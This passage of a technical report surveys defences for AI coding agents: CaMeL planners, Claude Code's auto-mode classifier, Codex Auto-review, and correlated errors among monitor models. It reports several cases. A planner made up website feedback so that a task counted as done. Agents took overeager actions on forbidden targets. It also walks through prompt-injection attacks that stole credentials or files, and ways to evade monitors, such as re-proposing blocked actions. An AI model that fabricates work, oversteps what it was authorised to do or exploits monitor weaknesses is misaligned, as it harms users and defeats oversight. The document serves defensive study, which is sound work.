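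Peters-Gill and colleagues published a full run that shows how badly a protected planner can do its job. The user asked the system to read two people's websites and send each of them feedback. The orchestrator's planner could not read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance, praising one for its "clean design" and the other for its engaging posts. The first site contained little more than an email address, and the second mentioned a fondness for hiking. Both also contained planted instructions, which the system ignored. The researchers count this as a completed task for multi-CaMeL, although the planner had made up the feedback.

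A planner can write a program that gives control back to the attacker. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to the corresponding tool. The file's contents could then determine the agent's actions, and a planted instruction succeeded. The program technically stayed within its plan because the planner had written every branch.

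Policies could have stopped this, but someone has to write and maintain them, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. However, *Sapien* (2026) uses a language model to write detailed policies from the user's request, and its results suggest that people may not need to write or check them. That would remove much of the work, but the risk of a bad policy would remain, as in *Trident*.

Strict policies also reduce task completion far more than multi-CaMeL's extra channel does. In the banking rerun, CaMeL without policies completed 67% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. When policies were enforced, it completed 37.5% with either model, and no attacks succeeded. All the multi-CaMeL results come from systems without policies, so a deployment that enforced them would probably complete fewer tasks than the table shows.

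Without policies, false data can pass through a sound plan. In the website run, the quarantined model extracted Dora's address from her page, and the system used it to invite her to a company's Slack workspace. An attacker who changed the address on the page could have received the invitation instead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models this danger formally. An injected instruction can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may contain anything the model received with the question, including secrets.

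Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are more exposed, because their plans need many more branches. Foerster and colleagues built a version of CaMeL for such agents. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan reached its routine step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy is hard to write for these agents because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

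Even careful tracking cannot prevent every attack. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose rules they proved correct, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The caterer's invoice presents the same problem, because if the user wants the system to pay whatever account the invoice names, the program can pay a thief while doing exactly what the user wanted.

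## A model that approves actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plans as it goes, unlike CaMeL. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, decides which of the agent's riskier actions may run. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for teams. According to its current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

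Auto mode replaces the prompt that asks a user to approve a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts, although they rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans when asked to approve them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode's classifier is approving prompts without reading them or skipping the checks.

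### From proposed action to verdict

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code compares the action with rules that the user or the user's company has set. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost anything, such as "any Python command".
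2. **Exempt actions.** The agent can read files and edit files in its working folder without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can check the edits afterwards in version control, which records every change. Certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, do not get this exemption.
3. **A fast filter.** Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
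4. **A slower second look.** If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. **The response.** An approved action runs. After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run.

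The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language. The first version had more than 20, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage, switching off logs and sending data to outsiders. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into soft and hard ones, and a user's explicit request can override only the soft ones. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work, but "force-push this branch" does.

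Even a hard rule depends on the classifier applying it correctly. A company that needs a guarantee has to use a deny rule, which code enforces before the classifier runs. Instructions in conversation are weaker than hard rules. The classifier applies a user's "don't push" by rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

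### What Claude Code hides from the classifier

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Claude Code removes the agent's messages and tool results from the classifier's input. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed.

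Removing tool results keeps most text written by strangers out of the classifier's input. Suppose a file contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never reads that file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere.

The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, it may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. A version Anthropic tested that also read the agent's messages and tool results performed worse on overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

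Some outside text can still reach the classifier. The classifier reads the agent's tool calls, which an attacker can influence by hijacking the agent. Anthropic stops the classifier from taking auto mode settings from a project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include settings that grant it permissions. But the classifier does read the project's CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can change that file can put text in front of it.

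A separate scanner, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attack therefore has to get past the probe, persuade the agent and lead to an action the classifier accepts. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than getting past either layer alone.

That argument is weaker for an attack that looks like routine work at every stage. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions include running a tool called fetch-model-files before the tests. The tool steals data, but neither the instructions nor the command looks unusual. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. The default rules against downloading and running code might catch this command, but they exempt packages the project already lists, so a malicious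 package on that list would probably pass.

### Why a worker mistakes its orchestrator for the user

In a worker's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up some old branches, and the orchestrator, on its own, tells a worker, "Delete every remote branch older than 30 days." When the worker issues the delete command, a classifier that reads only the worker's conversation finds an explicit request for that exact action and could mistake the orchestrator's guess for the user's consent.

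This resembles the boundary laundering that defeated separate CaMeL agents, and the classifier gives the user's words a great deal of weight. *Ajar* (2026) tested single actions and found that auto mode allowed every one when the instruction to take it was in the user's input. *Ajar* got verdicts on the actions themselves only after moving the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

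Claude Code therefore checks delegated work at three points:

- **Before the worker starts**, the classifier reviews the task while it is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. It can refuse to let the worker start.
- **While the worker runs**, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the orchestrator's own actions.
- **When the worker finishes**, the classifier reviews what it did and what it reported, in case something it read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the report but still delivers it.

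The check before the worker starts matters most, because a bad instruction that passes it can make later actions look authorised. The final check comes after the worker has acted, and a warning may not stop the orchestrator from using the report. In Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI tests, an orchestrator ran malicious code even though a worker had written warnings beside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists a related unsolved problem, which is that an attacker can use a subagent to make an injection look trustworthy if the system trusts the subagent's report more than raw tool output.

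### After repeated denials

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how often a hijacked or persistent agent can retry.

An unattended run may have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run at the limit. The current documentation describes a weaker safeguard, in which Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so the agent can keep proposing variations.

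### Anthropic's own figures from March 2026

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but Sonnet 5 is now the default.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
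| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. Anthropic accepted nearly three times as many missed overeager actions to cut false alarms by about 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would hit a false alarm about once every 12 harmless actions.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

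In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change caused more problems than it solved.

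### Testers who clicked "approve"

For the August article, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

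Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because the testers and the classifier have different miss rates, φ, the measure of shared error, needs its general formula:

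φ = (137 × 110 − 800 × 6) / √(143 × 910 × 937 × 116) ≈ 0.09

The φ of 0.09 understates how much the testers and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes, because the testers missed so many more commands than the classifier that φ could not have exceeded 0.14. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. A tester working behind the classifier would have caught six of its 116 misses, compared with about 16 expected if their errors had been independent.

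The testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend, in some cases, among people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot's code and 3.8 for Devin's, but changed little for Codex and Cursor. Better code could explain part of the increase.

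The tester study is good evidence that people who see many prompts are poor monitors. It is weaker evidence about an engineer working on a live database, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging consent in unclear cases. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, so the 89% figure does not account for the classifier's false alarms.

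Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

### Attacks by Apollo Research

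In a two-week test with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had used to make the new version, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

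The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes did more than block the examples Apollo had supplied. But Apollo apparently wrote those attacks before it could study the new version's weaknesses, since Anthropic mentions no further round of attacks designed against that version.

### Codex's Auto-review and the 720 attacks

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it relies more on a sandbox. Codex can work freely inside the sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handles 9,280 without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven.

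OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer reads the tool results that Claude Code hides from its classifier, and can also look things up itself. This helps it identify what an action will affect but exposes it to text from an attacker. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The rate for injections fell to 90.2% when other kinds of damage were included, though OpenAI considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests that a user had approved, but this is a weak test of its judgement because users approve nearly everything.

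Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers no deterministic guarantee and does not defend against a scheming model, one that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company was still working to block them when the article appeared.

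Anthropic commissioned the security firm Trajectory Labs to test both products in July 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with instructions hidden in outside content, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. It had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison.

| Agent | Reviewing model on | Permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
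| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

No attack succeeded in 720 attempts against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks tuned against auto mode.

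The zero is also weak evidence that the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier and the probe had almost nothing to stop.

Codex's higher rate came from a harder test of its reviewer, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted many more harmful actions. Successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 with Auto-review, but part of the drop came from the sandbox, which Codex's unrestricted mode removes. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

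Willison would like more independent confirmation of the result on prompt injection. Anthropic's own figures for determined attackers are less reassuring. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

### An independent test with 81% misses

The first independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 requests for routine system maintenance, which asked Claude Code to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files and remove old branches. They placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it had to leave alone. In one family of tasks, a user's old job was next to a colleague's.

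The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden target. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. Claude Opus labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited a file in the project folder that listed the jobs or stored objects. In this simulated setting, that had the same effect as the command. Auto mode exempts such edits from the classifier, so all 51 that were out of bounds went through. The classifier therefore fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. The exemption would matter less in a project whose folder contains only source code, but many companies control their servers through files like these.

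Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 dangerous ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. When a task involved live systems instead of test systems, auto mode's overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier seems to have reacted more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it.

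Ji and colleagues say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an overeager action is often easier to recognise.

### When nobody has stated the rule

A November 2026 follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, explains most of the remaining gap. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, who work at universities in Canada, Australia, Singapore and China, gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%), Codex's reviewer missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

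The researchers then looked for the rule that each action had broken. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say whose. The benchmark's answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files.

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request to state which targets the agent could change. They resubmitted the same recorded actions for approval, with and without the sentence.

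| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Much of the 81% therefore depended on whether a model could guess a rule that nobody had told it. Under Anthropic's instructions, though, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions even without knowing the exact rule. The instructions tell it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they give "clean up my branches" as an example of a request too vague to permit a mass deletion.

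Stating the rule also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action that the researchers labelled out of bounds. But the sentences came from the answer key, and users who write their own will sometimes leave something out.

A stronger classifier did not solve the problem. Replacing Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from ten of 24 to one, but only because Opus refused to carry out the slower check at all, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. Stronger models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

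The experiment also measured the effect of hiding tool results. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common checking procedure, with the rules stated. Without tool results, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because a command such as "cancel job 4812" does not show who owns the job. With tool results, they missed 4%. The researchers put no hostile text in those results, so the test measures the benefit of showing them but not the added risk of injection.

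Yang and colleagues also found that the classifier's decisions were inconsistent. They gave it Claude Code's 24 out-of-bounds actions three times, along with the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. An agent may therefore get a blocked action approved by proposing it again, which makes the weaker limit on unattended runs more of a concern.

Codex's reviewer made another kind of mistake, approving actions that it had identified as lacking the user's permission. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of those 16 mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

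### What Anthropic leaves to the sandbox

Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and does not present it as a security boundary. Anthropic relies on the sandbox to limit the damage when the classifier fails. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to confine the agent's changes to its working folder and to block network access by default. A user can run auto mode or the sandbox without the other.

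The classifier and the sandbox can also work together. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the agent must list the sites it will contact. The classifier judges that list along with the command, and if it approves them, code blocks connections to any other site. The classifier could still approve a bad site if the request is persuasive.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the company wants limits that do not depend on a model's judgement. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt hid, among routine setup steps, a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a model that checks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only network controls and keeping the credentials out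 of reach would have stopped the attack.

Anthropic has since added a hard rule against sending out data, which a user's request cannot override. That rule might stop the same prompt today, but the classifier still has to detect the data theft. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a firmer protection. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and keeps the user's credentials outside it, so the code cannot steal them regardless of any model's output.

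Fixed controls have failed too. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher planted a file with hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the filter let the upload through because it allowed that destination. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the current session's key.

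For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. That may not work well, since testers in the study refused only about one in six dangerous commands, even early in a session.

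## How often language models make the same mistakes

A second approval model could catch some of the dangerous actions that the first one misses, unless the two make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often different language models fail on the same items, mostly using exam questions because their answers are known. Models from different companies share far more mistakes than they would if their mistakes were independent, and more accurate models tend to share more.

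### Why plain agreement misleads

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time.

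Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, the two quantities work like this:

- Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
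- Chance agreement is the rate for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. Suppose two models agree on 88% of four-option questions and are completely certain of every answer. If each is 90% accurate, chance agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is about 0.36. If each is 50% accurate, chance agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.82. Unlike an older measure called error consistency, CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

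Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 openly available models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of it.

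### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
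| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row combines three coefficients from their regression. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer, so two highly accurate models from different companies may have more mistakes in common than two less accurate ones from the same company.

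Some of the gap between 60% and the 33% expected from random guessing probably comes from the questions, though. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, and two students who had never met would often choose the same ones.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. A developer who chose them as monitors because they came from different companies would have gained almost no protection on those questions.

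Nobody has established why unrelated models resemble each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that the major models are trained on much of the same internet text and then on similar human feedback. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those figures overstate how similar the models' misjudgments are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even two unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors.

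### Grading by a model with the same blind spots

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades the work of others. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

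Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since a good model should get a high score and also resembles a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all of them.

When a language model judge favors models similar to itself, this is called affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. A judge can show this bias without any such preference, because if it gets a question wrong, it will mark the same wrong answer correct whichever model wrote it. Kim and colleagues found the pattern this would produce. Each judge on Helm overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more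 accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

Models that make similar judgements can also block the same things. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates, and some employers used the same model, so errors shared by different models don't explain the whole difference. Still, if one monitor mistakenly blocks an agent's harmless action, a different monitor may block it too.

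### Nine judges with about two votes

Developers sometimes use a panel of models and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and calculated φ, the correlation between two models' errors, for every pair of judges. The average was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

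effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on the first set of sentences, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first set and were wrong on about 9% of them.

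Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, the panel also had only about two effective votes on a test that involved choosing the better of two answers.

The average pairwise correlation in a panel of three or more is not enough to predict how often every member fails at once. If three monitors each miss half of all dangerous actions, and no two monitors' misses are correlated, all three could miss the same action a quarter of the time or never, depending on how their misses overlap.

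Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations would predict. He tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems, a few mistakes in the official answers could account for much of the difference.

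Chen's results also suggest that using models from different developers does not make their errors much more independent. In a group of 15 leading and cheaper models, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On one harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Two models that accept the same false claim

A monitor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, so it can be wrong about a dangerous action in only one way. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied this kind of verdict by giving 15 open-weight models from five families a set of fixed claims and recording which ones each model accepted as true. The claims came from five datasets and included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about a short passage. They compared every available pair of models on each dataset,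 making 498 comparisons in total.

Their main measure is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. It corresponds to the joint miss rate of two monitors and follows the same formula, with separate error rates for the two models.

The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways. One used the model's output, the probability it gave to answering "Yes". The other used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the claim). A probe might detect that a claim is false even when the model answers "Yes".

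The models' outputs were biased towards "Yes", which pushed false agreement up to 30.2%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold so that outputs and probes accepted the same share of claims.

| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| False agreement expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra false agreement from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
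| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes reduced false agreement by almost a third because each probe made fewer mistakes. Their mistakes were no more independent than those of the outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but did no such training for the outputs.

Even with probes, a second model was a limited check because it disagreed with only about two-fifths of the better model's mistakes.

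### Why mixing model families helped so little

Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe. The mass-mean probe, which produced the figures above, uses the difference between average activations for true and false claims, while the logistic probe uses a standard statistical classifier.

| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
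|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. Lower correlation doesn't guarantee less false agreement, which also depends on how often each model errs. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor from the same family has the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.36 with the first, both will miss 4.2% of dangerous actions. With an equally accurate monitor from a different family and a correlation of 0.26, that figure would fall to 3.3%. But if the monitor from the different family missed 15% of dangerous actions, both would miss 4.3%, slightly more than with the same-family pair.

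Two of the five families in the experiment had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, mixed pairs still had about one point less false agreement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

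The benefit of using monitors from different model families was small in this comparison, but it could be larger for more accurate monitors, provided that switching families does not reduce accuracy much. The probes in this comparison had average error rates of about 17% to 21%, and at such rates the models would often fail together even if their errors were independent. For two monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous actions, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses by 16%. If each misses only 1%, the same cut reduces joint misses by 27%.

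False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a far larger spread than the average difference between same-family and mixed pairs. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring the specific pair's shared errors on realistic data instead of judging by who developed the models.

That usually requires knowing the right answers, but they also propose a partial check that does not. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check cannot detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, such mistakes made up 23% to 73% of the probes' shared errors.

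### When a model grades its own work

When a developer uses the same model as agent and monitor, the monitor may also favour its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all the answers, including their own, against pass-or-fail criteria. The criteria were instructions such as "no commas" in one benchmark and tests that the code had to pass in the other, LiveCodeBench.

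The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures from unrelated models. On the coding tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On the simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly above it.

On the coding tasks, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, more than for any other judge. Its ratio looks alarming because its few mistakes fell disproportionately on its own code. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a monitor that mostly reviews its own model's work.

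A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. Pombal and colleagues found that including good judges helped more than including judges from different families, which fits the results on false agreement.

A judge might pass its own bad code because it recognises the code as its own, or because it still has the misunderstanding that led to the bug. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate these explanations. On questions where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they measured how strongly the judge favoured that answer over a better one. They then replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again, so any remaining preference for the worse answer could not be due to the judge favouring its own.

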